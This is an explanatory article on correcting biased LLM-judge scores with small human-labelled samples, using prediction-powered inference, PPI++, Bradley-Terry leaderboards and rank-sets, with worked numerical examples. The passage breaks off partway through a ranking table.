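# Correcting LLM-judge scores with small human samples in benchmarks and model leaderboards

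## How a small human sample corrects a biased judge

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade another model's output, either by scoring one answer or by choosing the better of two. Benchmark makers use such judges because much of what people ask of chatbots, such as a cover letter or advice about a rash, has no answer key. People can grade these answers, but they are slow and cost money, while a judge can grade thousands in an afternoon.

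Much of this grading is done by pairwise votes, in which two chatbots answer the same prompt and a voter picks the answer they prefer. A chatbot's win rate against an opponent is the share of votes it wins, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks chatbots on such results. On Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known leaderboards, the voters are website visitors who see the two answers without the chatbots' names. A leaderboard that compares many chatbots usually gives each one a Bradley-Terry score, a measure of strength fitted so that the difference between two chatbots' scores predicts which one wins.

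The simplest case compares one chatbot with one opponent. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) score each comparison 1 if a person prefers the first chatbot's answer and 0 otherwise, so the human win rate is the mean of these scores. The same arithmetic applies to an average benchmark score, which is also a mean. Human labels are scarce and judge labels are plentiful, so a typical evaluation has a human sample of a few hundred items with both human and judge labels, and a judge-only set of thousands of items with only judge labels. The methods described here combine the two sets.

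### Where judges go wrong

Researchers have documented systematic mistakes in LLM judges. These mistakes don't average out over many verdicts, as random mistakes that fell equally on both sides would.

A judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave three small judges 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders and counted how often the two verdicts were inconsistent. The rate was 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Some judges consistently favor one position. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini showed no preference beyond what chance could explain. Frontier models may do better, since *The Format is the Filter* (2026) cites reports of much smaller position bias in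 frontier judges than in judges already in production use.

Position bias, at least, is easy to correct by having the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. Each verdict is scored from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). *The Format is the Filter* assumes that a verdict is the sum of the judge's preference between the answers, q, and its bias toward the first answer shown, b. One order then gives q + b and the swapped order gives −q + b. Subtracting the second score from the first and halving the result gives q.

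A judge's verdict can be wrong even if it stays the same when the two answers are swapped. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judges with reference verdicts from JudgeBench, a test set for judges. The judges matched the reference only 60–69% of the time on pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the swap, and 47–51% of the time, about chance, on pairs where it changed.

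Self-preference is harder to remove, because swapping the order of the answers does not reverse it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used tasks whose requirements a program can check, so whether an answer met them was not a matter of taste. When an answer had failed a requirement, judges could be more than 50% more likely to mark the requirement as met if the answer was their own. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the bias moved model scores by up to 10 points. Averaging several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Hiding the models' names also does little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer, and the effect was about as strong when the names were hidden.

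Most of the judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. A standard discount for long answers would therefore make some judges less accurate. Correcting a judge requires comparing its scores with human judgments on the answers being evaluated.

### Why more judge labels do not help

Suppose people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B on 55% of prompts, and the judge agrees with 82% of the human votes for A and 67% of those for B. The judge's win rate for A will then settle at 0.82 × 0.55 + 0.33 × 0.45, or about 0.60, which is 5 points too high. This calculation uses Chen and colleagues' formula for an uncorrected judge. The formula doesn't depend on the number of judge labels, so collecting more judge labels won't remove the bias.

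The confidence interval still shrinks as judge labels are added. A 95% interval has a half-width of about 1.96 standard errors, so 100 judge labels give 0.60 ± 0.096 and 10,000 give 0.60 ± 0.010. Coverage, the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true value, should be 95%. By the usual normal approximation, it is about 82% with 100 judge labels in this example, because the interval is usually wide enough to include the true value of 0.55. Coverage falls to roughly 10% with 1,000 labels and is practically zero with 10,000.

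A judge can be biased in this sense without favoring either chatbot. If it agrees with 80% of human votes for each chatbot and the true win rate is 0.70, its verdicts will average 0.62, because there are more wins to misjudge as losses than losses to misjudge as wins. Errors that are equally likely in both directions pull win rates toward 0.5, so strong and weak models look closer on a leaderboard than they are.

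*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tests such a correction on 860 essays by students learning English, written on four topics and already scored by trained raters. A panel of six LLM judges scored the essays again. On a small human-labelled subset, the panel's agreement with the raters, measured by Cohen's kappa to account for chance, was 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". A statistical test on the panel's scores found a difference between the topics that chance alone would produce about twice in 10,000 tries, but the raters' scores show no significant difference (p = 0.47). The panel had overrated the essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06, and with 860 scores these small biases were enough to produce a significant result. When Arawjo corrected the test with 30 human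 labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant. He then redrew the labelled essays 300 times, and the corrected test found a false difference in 5.0% of the draws, the rate it is designed to have.

### Measuring the bias and taking it out

The correction that he used is prediction-powered inference (PPI). It needs three averages:

- J, the judge's average on the judge-only set
- j, the judge's average on the human sample
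- H, the average human label on the human sample

The PPI estimate takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average gap between human and judge on the small one:

PPI estimate = J + (H − j)

If the judge's bias makes J 5 points too high on average, H − j averages −5 points, and adding it to J cancels the bias. This works for a bias of any size and from any source, so nobody needs to know whether the judge overrates long answers or its own prose. The resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out at the true human win rate.

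In an example with n = 200 prompts in the human sample and N = 10,000 in the judge-only set, people prefer chatbot A on 55% of the 200 prompts. The judge prefers A on 62% of the same 200 and on 60% of the other 10,000. The PPI estimate is 0.60 + (0.55 − 0.62) = 0.53.

The judge's average over 10,000 prompts is known to within 1 point. The gap between people and judge is estimated from only 200 prompts, and its precision depends on how well the two agree prompt by prompt. Suppose the correlation between human and judge labels, ρ, is 0.5, which in this example means that the judge and the human voter pick the same answer about three times in four. The gap then has a half-width of 6.8 points, and the PPI estimate has one of 6.9 points. The 200 human labels alone already gave 0.55 ± 6.9 points, so the 10,000 judge labels moved the estimate without making it more precise.

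Subtracting the judge's label from the human label removes the variation they share (some prompts suit chatbot A, for example) but adds the judge's own noise. When human and judge labels are about equally spread out, these two effects cancel at a correlation of 0.5. Below that correlation, plain PPI gives wider intervals than using the human labels alone.

### Giving the judge less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, repair this with a single number, λ (lambda), which sets how much the judge labels count:

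PPI++ estimate = H + λ × (J − j)

This is plain PPI with the terms reordered when λ = 1, and the human average alone when λ = 0. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ because J and j have the same long-run average, so their difference is zero on average.

This form also makes the judge's contribution clearer. Adding 10 points to every judge label leaves J − j unchanged, so the judge's overall level no longer matters. The judge's labels serve as a check on whether the 200 prompts were typical. In the example, the judge scored chatbot A 2 points higher on the human sample than on the other prompts, so the sample seems to favour A slightly, and the human average of 0.55 is probably a little high too. Plain PPI deducts the full 2 points, which is too much when the judge's labels correlate only moderately with human labels.

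The right deduction follows from the variance, the square of the standard error. Let σ be the standard deviation of the human labels and τ that of the judge labels. The two sets contain different prompts, so the errors of J are independent of those of H and j, and the variance of the estimate is

σ²/n − 2λρστ/n + λ²τ²(1/n + 1/N)

The first term is the variance of the human average alone. The second is the reduction that comes from the agreement between human and judge, and the third is the noise that the judge labels bring in. Since the reduction grows in proportion to λ and the noise with its square, a little weight on a mediocre judge always helps and a lot of weight can hurt. The sum is smallest at

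best λ = ρ × (σ/τ) / (1 + n/N)

Apart from the last factor, this is the slope of a line fitted through the data with judge labels on one axis and human labels on the other, that is, the number of points by which the human label tends to rise when the judge's rises by one. Putting the best λ back into the variance gives

smallest variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N))

which is the human-only variance times a factor that cannot exceed 1. In practice the analyst estimates λ from the same data. The guarantee that PPI++ does no worse than the human sample alone is therefore a large-sample result, and a few dozen labels can stray from it.

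In the example, the spreads are nearly equal and n/N is only 0.02, so the best λ is about 0.5. The estimate is 0.55 + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.62) = 0.54. The variance factor is 1 − 0.25/1.02 = 0.755, which reduces the half-width from 6.9 to 6.0 points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% half-width | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 labels | 0.60 | 1.0 point | none: the bias remains |
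| Human sample alone, 200 labels | 0.55 | 6.9 points | 200 |
| PPI (λ = 1) | 0.53 | 6.9 points | about 200 |
| PPI++ (λ ≈ 0.5) | 0.54 | 6.0 points | about 265 |

Angelopoulos and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with 10,000 machine-labelled items and three levels of noise in the machine labels. PPI++ behaved like plain PPI when there was little noise and like the human sample alone when there was heavy noise. At the middle level, it clearly beat both. That setting closely resembles the example above, because the variance formula implies that plain PPI gains nothing, while the best λ cuts the variance nearly in half.

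### Effective sample size and interval width

The last column of the table needs a definition. The effective sample size, as Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) use it in *AutoEval Done Right*, is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. For PPI++ it is

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N))

Arawjo's formula looks different because his N counts all the items, labelled and unlabelled, but it gives the same answer. In the example, 200 divided by 0.755 is about 265, so using the judge is equivalent to having about 65 additional human labels.

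The effective sample size grew by nearly a third, but the interval became only 13% narrower, because its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A 25% gain in effective sample size narrows the interval by about 11%, and doubling it narrows the interval by 29%. Halving the width takes four times the labels. Papers on these methods tend to report effective sample sizes, which give the larger-looking number. This is the right scale for someone paying annotators, because it converts directly into money, but the width matters more to a reader who wants to know whether one chatbot is really ahead of another. In the example, the interval of 0.54 ± 6.0 points still includes 0.50, so we can't tell whether people prefer chatbot A.

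The gain in precision depends mostly on the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. At ρ = 0.3 the 200 human labels would have given an effective sample of 219 and a half-width of 6.6 points, while at ρ = 0.7 they would have given 385 and 5.0 points. The size of the judge-only set matters much less once it is several times larger than the human sample, so the judge's agreement with people limits the savings however many labels it supplies. In the example, the effective sample would be 229 with 200 judge-only prompts, 253 with 1,000, 265 with 10,000, and 267 with an unlimited supply.

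### What the correction assumes

None of this works unless the human sample and the judge-only set are random draws from the same population. The gap H − j measures the judge's bias on the prompts that people labelled, and the estimate applies it to prompts that nobody labelled. If the annotators took the short prompts first, or the ones that looked interesting, the correction describes the judge's behaviour on short or interesting prompts. Arawjo's advice is to draw the items for labelling completely at random from the full dataset, and he treats this as a requirement. (An evaluator can deliberately label some items more often than others, but then has to know the probabilities and reweight by them.)

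Leaderboards can violate the condition without anyone noticing. Judges favour the output of their own model family, so the bias on one chatbot's answers may differ from the bias on another's. Human labels for older models do not show how the judge scores a new one, so an evaluator who reuses the old correction is assuming that the bias is the same.

Developers often tune the judge's prompt by looking at cases where the judge and the annotators disagree. If those same cases later serve as the human sample, the judge will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo recommends tuning on separate data, and he counts it as contamination even if a developer only glances at the disagreements and then adjusts the wording. His software reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and he advises at least 30 per condition. A handful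 of labels is too few for the formulas above, which rely on averages being roughly normally distributed and on a decent estimate of λ.

The second assumption is that the human label is what we want to estimate. PPI moves the judge's average toward what the annotators would have said, so if they favor answers for being long or flattering, even a perfectly corrected win rate reproduces that bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a study of judges that score answers against a rubric, warns that human ratings have their own biases. "Unbiased" in this literature means unbiased relative to the people who did the labelling. A leaderboard of popular votes and a panel of physicians could therefore give the same chatbot different win rates, both correct in this sense.

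### The origin of the method

The idea predates LLM judges. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied it to automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which score a text by how many words it shares with a reference text. They used control variates, a standard technique for reducing noise in simulations. The technique tracks a second quantity that is correlated with the one of interest and has a known average, then adjusts the estimate according to how far the second quantity's sample average is from its known average. People rated a random sample of system outputs, the metric scored every output, and the estimator combined the two. For a mean, this is nearly the PPI++ estimate, except that it treats the metric's overall average as known exactly, as if the judge-only set were unlimited.

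On news summaries and answers to search questions, the method reduced the number of human judgments needed by only 7–13%, partly because the metrics correlated weakly with human judgment. For one question-answering system, the correlation between ROUGE and human judgment on individual answers was 0.31. To halve the number of judgments needed, a metric needs a correlation of at least 0.71, even if annotators are perfectly consistent. The estimator was not the problem, because Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator using the same metric and judgments has a lower worst-case variance.

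The other problem was noise in the human ratings. When people rated the overall quality of summaries, their disagreement about a single summary produced as much variance as the real differences between summaries. Even a perfect metric could then at best halve the number of labels needed, because no metric can predict this disagreement. (The formulas above already include this noise in ρ, which is the correlation with individual human labels.) Asking people to edit each summary until it was good, and counting the edits, cut the relative noise by a factor of about three, but it also changed what the evaluation measured.

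Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues published prediction-powered inference (PPI) in *Science* in 2023 as a general method for scientists who want to use machine-learning predictions in place of scarce measurements. It could estimate means, regression coefficients and other quantities, but the computation was often impractical, and poor predictions could make the confidence intervals wider than those from the measurements alone. PPI++ addressed both problems the same year. Boyeau and colleagues then brought the method back to model evaluation, where language models such as GPT-4 had replaced counts of shared words as the automatic grader.

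## Rating chatbots from human votes and GPT-4o-mini votes

Raw win rates are a poor way to compare many chatbots on a leaderboard, because a chatbot that mostly met weak opponents wins more often than an equally good one that met strong ones. Each pair of chatbots also gets few votes. Twenty chatbots form 190 pairs, so 16,000 votes average about 84 per pair, and a human sample of 1,000 votes averages about five. Boyeau and colleagues therefore apply PPI++ to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the votes to estimate one score per chatbot.

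### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose chatbots A and B have scores a and b. When both answer the same prompt, the model assumes that a voter prefers B with probability

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b))

If two chatbots have equal scores, each wins half the votes. If B's score is 0.4 higher, B wins 60% of them, and if it is 0.8 higher, B wins 69%. On the chess-style scale that leaderboards usually use, 0.4 is about 70 points. Only differences between scores matter, so the analyst can fix one chatbot's score at zero and measure the others relative to it.

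The model uses votes on one pair of chatbots to help estimate the result for another. If people prefer B to A 60% of the time and C to B 60% of the time, then C's score is about 0.8 above A's, and the model predicts that C beats A 69% of the time even if nobody has compared them. The prediction can be wrong, since C may have some trait that loses votes only against A. But without an assumption like this, five votes per pair would be too few to rank twenty chatbots.

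Fitting the scores is a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting an outcome with two possible values. Each vote becomes a row of data with one column per chatbot, holding −1 for A, +1 for B and 0 for everyone else. The outcome y is 1 if the voter preferred B and 0 if the voter preferred A. Writing s for the difference b − a, the loss on one vote is

loss = log(1 + e^s) − y × s

This loss is larger when the model gave the actual winner a lower probability. If the model gave B a 60% chance, the loss is 0.51 when B wins and 0.92 when A wins. The regression picks the scores with the smallest average loss, which are also the scores that make the observed votes most probable. LMArena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, fits a Bradley-Terry model in its open-source leaderboard code.

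### Correcting the loss

PPI++ corrects the average loss in the same way that it corrects a win rate:

corrected loss = average loss on the human votes in the human sample
− λ × average loss on the judge's votes on the same items
+ λ × average loss on the judge's votes in the judge-only set

The first term alone gives the ordinary leaderboard that one would fit to the human sample. The third alone would give the judge's own leaderboard, with all the judge's biases. The second term estimates the third from fewer items, so the two cancel on average, whatever scores we try out. That leaves the expected loss on human votes, and the scores that minimise it are the ones that an unlimited supply of human votes would give. (Strictly speaking, only the loss is unbiased. The fitted scores have a small bias, as in any logistic regression, which fades as the human sample grows.)

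As long as λ is between 0 and 1, subtracting a loss does not leave the total with several minima or none. The curvature of the loss depends on which chatbots met, not on who won, so the two terms on the human sample have the same curvature. Together they count with weight 1 − λ, which is never negative in this range.

With two chatbots, minimising the corrected loss gives a predicted win rate of H + λ × (J − j), which is the PPI++ estimate from the previous section. The win rate of 0.54 in that section's example becomes a lead of log(0.54/0.46), or 0.16, with a half-width of about 0.24.

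Each of the twenty chatbots in effect gets its own correction. The fit compares how often the judge picked that chatbot in the human sample and in the judge-only set, then adjusts the chatbot's human record to account for the difference. This corrects for a judge that overrates answers from its own model family, provided that the family's chatbots appear in the human sample. However, each correction rests on fewer votes. In a human sample of 1,000 votes, each chatbot takes part in about 100.

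A chatbot with no human votes at all gets no correction. Lowering λ doesn't help, because λ multiplies everything that the data contain about that chatbot, and its score comes out as the judge's uncorrected verdict. New models are in this position on the day of their release. (Arena, as LMArena now calls itself, has a 2026 product for such models that is also named AutoEval, but it is a separate system built on reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers.)

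All the scores share a single λ. By default, ppi_py, the Python package that Boyeau and colleagues recommend, picks the value that minimises the total variance and keeps λ between 0 and 1. If the judge is good at assessing some chatbots and poor at others, a shared λ gives it too little weight on the first group and too much on the second.

### Using the judge's probabilities

So far the judge's votes have been 1 or 0, but a language model asked which answer is better also assigns a probability to replying "A" and to replying "B". An evaluator with access to these probabilities can use them directly. Boyeau and colleagues extended the method to judges that supply them.

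The extension is easy because y enters the Bradley-Terry loss only through the product y × s. Replacing y with 0.7 gives 0.7 times the loss for a win by B plus 0.3 times the loss for a win by A, which is the expected loss if B has a 70% chance of winning. The formula for the corrected loss stays the same except for the judge's labels.

A judge that only picks a winner discards information about how divided people are. For example, a judge might know exactly how opinion divides on four equally common kinds of prompt, where people prefer response B 95%, 55%, 45% and 5% of the time. If it has to pick a winner, it treats the 55% prompts the same as the 95% ones, and its picks have a correlation of 0.5 with individual human votes. If it reports probabilities instead, the correlation is 0.64. For a simple win rate estimated from 200 human labels and 10,000 prompts labeled only by the judge, the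 effective sample size would be 265 with the picks and 334 with the probabilities.

Real judges fall short of this ideal. When an overconfident judge gives a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 nearly every time, its outputs are almost the same as hard choices, so most of the gain disappears. The estimate remains valid because the correction doesn't require accurate probabilities.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) compares several ways of ranking answers using only judges' votes. "Hard BT" fits a Bradley-Terry model to the judges' choices, and "soft BT" fits one to their probabilities. Another version first applies temperature scaling, which uses human judgments to make each judge's probabilities more or less extreme. Scaling can correct overconfidence, but it never changes which of two answers a judge favours, so a judge biased toward the wrong chatbot stays biased. PPI++ uses the human labels to remove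 that bias.

### The Chatbot Arena experiment

Boyeau and colleagues took 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena on twenty chatbots from 2023 and 2024, ranging from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to small open models such as Starling-7B. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, vote on the same pairs of answers.

Every pair now had both a human vote and a GPT-4o-mini vote, so they could simulate having few human labels. They drew part of the data at random as the human sample, hid the human votes on the rest, and estimated the Bradley-Terry scores. They treated the scores from the full set of human votes as the truth. They repeated this with 250 random splits and compared PPI++ with plain PPI and with using the human sample alone.

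PPI++ came closer to the true scores than the human sample alone and raised the effective sample size by 20 to 25%, which corresponds to intervals 9 to 11% narrower.

These gains are modest for thousands of extra votes, and the formula for a win rate roughly shows why. With a large judge-only set, a gain of 20 to 25% corresponds to a correlation of 0.41 to 0.45 between judge and voter. If wins divide about evenly, the two pick the same answer roughly 71% of the time. Voters also disagree among themselves, which limits how much a better judge could help.

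In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that a judge cut the number of human annotations needed by up to 12.2% off the shelf and by up to 24.8% after fine-tuning. Boyeau and colleagues' 20 to 25% increase in effective sample size is equivalent to needing 17 to 20% fewer annotations. Their gain with an off-the-shelf judge is therefore somewhat larger than Zhou and colleagues' 12.2%, but by less than the raw percentages suggest.

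The intervals also contained the true scores about as often as they should:

| Intended coverage | Human sample alone | PPI (λ = 1) | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 92% | 90% |
| 85% | 85% | 88% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 82% | 79% |

Coverage for PPI++ fell short only once, at 79% instead of 80%, a gap small enough to be chance, so its narrower intervals reflect real precision. Coverage could still fall short for a chatbot with only a dozen human votes. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* warns that automatic judges can in practice make an evaluation less efficient than human labels alone, and proposes a variant whose guarantees hold for finite samples.

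### The earlier claim of 50%

The abstract of the first version of *AutoEval Done Right*, a March 2024 preprint, reported that the method increased the effective sample size "by up to 50% on experiments with gpt-4". The abstract of the version published in 2025 gives no figure.

The 50% referred to an easier target, the average win rate of one chatbot, GPT-3.5-turbo, against the others. It also came from different data, 3,355 pairs of answers from six chatbots to the questions in MT-bench, an older benchmark. GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the six chatbots. Where several people had rated the same pair, Boyeau and colleagues averaged their votes. Averaging removes some of the disagreement that no judge can predict, so it probably made the judge look more useful than it would be against single votes.

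An early version reported a gain of 20 to 25% for the Bradley-Terry scores of those six chatbots. The later experiment changed the judge, the chatbots and the voters, but the gain stayed in the same range. The lower figure is therefore the one to use when budgeting for a leaderboard.

The paper does report gains of about 50%, but in other fields. One experiment estimates the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each classifier's own confidence, the probability it gives to its top answer, serves as the judge. Another experiment ranks models that predict how mutations affect a protein, using a separate prediction model, VESPA, as a stand-in for laboratory measurements.

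On ImageNet, plain PPI did almost as well as PPI++, as one would expect with well-calibrated probabilities. If items with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time, for example, the best λ is close to 1. In the protein experiment, plain PPI did worse than using the laboratory measurements alone, while PPI++ gained about 50%. When Boyeau and colleagues replaced VESPA with a mediocre predictor, PPI++ still gained 10%.

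The ImageNet gain shrinks when labels are plentiful. With 10,000 labelled images, the 90% interval narrowed by 13%, from 1.37 percentage points to 1.19, and efficiency rose by 29% instead of 50%. The experiment used ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 images, so the judge-only set was only four times as large as the human sample. The formula for effective sample size predicts a loss of roughly this size at that ratio.

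Coverage in that test was 93% for all three methods, although the intervals were built for 90%. This is probably because the human sample made up a fifth of the images that defined the true accuracy, so the estimates were about 10% closer to it than they would be for a fresh population. That alone would raise coverage from 90% to 93%. The Chatbot Arena experiment has the same design, so its coverage may also be slightly inflated, though by very little when the human sample is a small part of the 16,000 votes.

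### From intervals to ranks

To rank the chatbots, Boyeau and colleagues put a confidence interval around each score and give two chatbots the same rank if their intervals overlap. Out of twenty ordinary 90% intervals, two on average would miss the true score, so they use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 10% error among all the intervals. Each of the twenty may then miss only 0.5% of the time, which keeps the chance of any miss to at most 10%. The corrected intervals are about 71% wider than ordinary 90% intervals.

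Such wide intervals produce many ties, and a small gain in precision can break some of them. Suppose every interval has a half-width of 0.16 after the Bonferroni correction. Two chatbots then get different ranks only if their scores are more than 0.32 apart. A chatbot that leads the runner-up by 0.30 wins 57% of the votes between them but is still tied for first. If the judge raises the effective sample size by 25%, the half-width falls to 0.143, a gap of 0.29 is enough to separate two chatbots, and the leader ranks first alone.

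Boyeau and colleagues measured the quality of a ranking by its correlation with the ranking from the full data. Ties lower this correlation, so a method can raise it by narrowing the intervals, even if the order of the scores stays the same. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, the PPI++ ranks correlated better with the true ranks than those from human votes alone. The tie rule can strongly amplify a gain. In the protein experiment with 1,000 labels, Boyeau and colleagues report a five-fold improvement in the ranking from an effective sample only about 50% larger. Intervals that are too narrow would also break ties, but wrongly, so the ranking results mean little without the coverage results.

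The overlap rule, which separates two chatbots only if their intervals don't overlap, is stricter than necessary for testing whether their scores differ. If the errors in the two scores are independent, they partly offset each other in the difference. In the example, testing the difference directly would require a gap of about 0.28, even with a Bonferroni correction for all 190 pairs. That test would therefore separate the two chatbots using the human votes alone.

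The choice of which chatbot to set at zero worsens the problem with the overlap rule. Every other score is measured against that chatbot, so noise in its record widens all the other intervals. This noise cancels when we subtract one of those scores from another, but not when we only check whether their intervals overlap.

Ties can also be inconsistent. Chatbot A's interval may overlap B's, and B's may overlap C's, while A's doesn't overlap C's. A and C would then each have to share a rank with B but not with each other, which is impossible. Rank-sets avoid this problem by giving each chatbot a range of possible positions.

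### When the human sample is not random

Everything so far assumes that the human sample is a random draw. Boyeau and colleagues tested on ImageNet what happens when it is not. They made an image more likely to enter the human sample the more probability one classifier, ResNet-101, gave to a particular one of the 1,000 image classes. They then built 90% intervals, first as if the sample were random and then with weights to compensate:

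| Labelled images | Coverage without weights | Coverage with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 91% |
| 100 | 38% | 92% |
| 200 | 24% | 92% |
| 300 | 20% | 94% |
| 400 | 17% | 93% |
| 500 | 16% | 93% |

Without weights, more labels made coverage worse because the interval narrowed around the wrong value. The same thing happens when an evaluator keeps adding votes from an uncorrected judge, but here the labels were correct and the error came entirely from how the items to label were chosen.

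The weight w of an item is its frequency in the whole population divided by its frequency in the human sample. Suppose half of all prompts are short and half are long, but annotators preferred short ones, so that 80% of the human sample is short. A short prompt then gets the weight 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and a long one gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. For a win rate, the correct estimate is

λ × J + average over the human sample of w × (human label − λ × judge label)

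and for Bradley-Terry scores it is

corrected loss = average over the human sample of w × (human loss − λ × judge loss)
+ λ × average judge loss on the judge-only set

The formulas in the paper's appendix differ from these in applying w only to the human term and leaving the judge's term on the human sample unweighted. That brings back a bias, because the judge's average on a lopsided sample no longer matches its average on the judge-only set, so the two judge terms don't cancel.

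The example with short and long prompts shows the size of the problem. Say that people prefer chatbot A on 50% of short prompts and 60% of long ones, so the true win rate is 0.55, and that the judge prefers A on 55% and 65%. With λ = 0.5 and samples large enough to ignore chance, the three versions give:

| Version | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.52 + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.57) | 0.535 |
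| Weight on the human term only, as printed | 0.55 + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.57) | 0.565 |
| Weight on both terms | 0.55 + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.60) | 0.55 |

In this case, the printed formula is off by as much as using no weights, but in the opposite direction. The ppi_py code correctly multiplies the whole difference by w, for both means and logistic regression. The ImageNet experiment probably did the same, because the coverage of its weighted intervals stayed above 90% throughout, while a leftover bias would normally have lowered coverage as the number of labels grew.

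Weights remove the bias but reduce precision, because a few long prompts now represent half the population. By the usual approximation, 200 labels with these weights give about as much precision as 128 randomly chosen ones. Even if a judge then increases the effective sample size by 25%, it reaches only 160, which is less than 200 random labels would have provided without a judge.

Boyeau and colleagues designed the uneven sampling themselves, so they had the information they needed to estimate the weights. When annotators pick their own prompts, the evaluator has to guess how they chose, and weighting cannot correct for kinds of prompts they never labelled.

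Leaderboards can often record the probability of showing each pair of chatbots, because the platform chooses which pair a visitor sees. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses these probabilities for leaderboards that choose the next pair based on earlier votes. Its estimator adds up the judge's predictions for every pair and corrects them with the human votes, giving more weight to votes on pairs that the platform was unlikely to show.

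## Giving each chatbot a range of possible ranks

A numbered leaderboard looks the same whether first place leads second by 20 points or half a point. If two chatbots are equally good, one still ranks higher, and a new set of votes would reverse their order about half the time. Confidence intervals around the scores show some of this uncertainty, but ranking by whether intervals overlap can produce ties that contradict one another.

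In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) give each chatbot a rank-set, the range of positions it could hold given the uncertainty in the data. A chatbot with the rank-set 2–4 could be second, third or fourth. Like Boyeau and colleagues, they use PPI++ to combine human and judge votes.

### Win probabilities instead of Bradley-Terry scores

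Chatzi and colleagues rank chatbots by win probability, the probability that people prefer a chatbot's answer to that of another chatbot picked at random. With four chatbots, each one's win probability is the average of its three head-to-head win rates.

They have two objections to Bradley-Terry scores. The first is that these scores assume transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C. Real preferences can be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time, the fitted model gives all three the same score and wrongly predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning every match. Each chatbot's win probability is also 50%, but that correctly describes its average result.

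The second objection, as Chatzi and colleagues put it on their conference poster, is that Bradley-Terry "cannot handle ties". The basic model has only two outcomes, but analysts can count a tie as half a win for each side. Chatzi and colleagues count it as a win for neither, which can change the ranking. Under their method, a chatbot that wins 40% of its votes, ties 20% and loses 40% ranks behind one that wins 45% and loses 55%, but it would rank ahead if ties counted as half-wins.

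When every pair of chatbots meets equally often, the two measures give the same order, apart from ties, because the Bradley-Terry fit then matches each chatbot's total number of wins. Chatzi and colleagues' experiments have this balanced design, so avoiding Bradley-Terry changed their rankings less than the objections suggest.

Win probabilities require votes on every pair of chatbots, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of chatbots, from 66 pairs for 12 chatbots to 4,950 for 100. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical when there are many chatbots. A chatbot's win probability also depends on which other chatbots are included, so adding one that does well against A but badly against B can move A below B without any new votes between A and B.

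### From votes to rank-sets

The method starts with a PPI++ estimate of each chatbot's win probability, H + λ × (J − j), where the three averages now cover the votes involving that chatbot. All the chatbots again share one λ.

It then estimates how the errors in these win probabilities are related. A lucky vote for A over B raises A's estimated win rate and lowers B's, so the two errors are linked. The covariance matrix, Σ, records the variance of each estimate and the covariance of each pair.

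The next step turns the estimates into a single confidence region. A list of k win probabilities is a point in k-dimensional space, and the region contains every point x that is close enough to the estimated point θ̂:

(x − θ̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − θ̂) ≤ c

The left side is a squared distance measured in standard errors. The cutoff c is the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, so the region contains the true point in about 95% of repeated experiments. The region is an ellipse for two chatbots and an ellipsoid for more.

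For each pair of chatbots, the points where the two have equal win probabilities form a flat surface through this space. With two chatbots, it is the diagonal line on the graph. If the ellipsoid crosses the surface, the data allow either order. If the whole ellipsoid lies on one side, every point in it has the same chatbot ahead. Checking this takes no geometry, because the ellipsoid stays on one side exactly when

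difference between the two estimates > √c × standard error of the difference

A chatbot's rank-set runs from its best possible rank to its worst. The best is 1 plus the number of chatbots clearly above it, and the worst is k minus the number clearly below it.

Suppose four chatbots have the win probabilities in the table, and the standard error of every difference is 0.03. For k = 4, √c is 3.08, so two chatbots are clearly different if their estimates are more than 0.092 apart.

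| Chatbot | Estimated win probability | Clearly above it | Clearly below it | Rank-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
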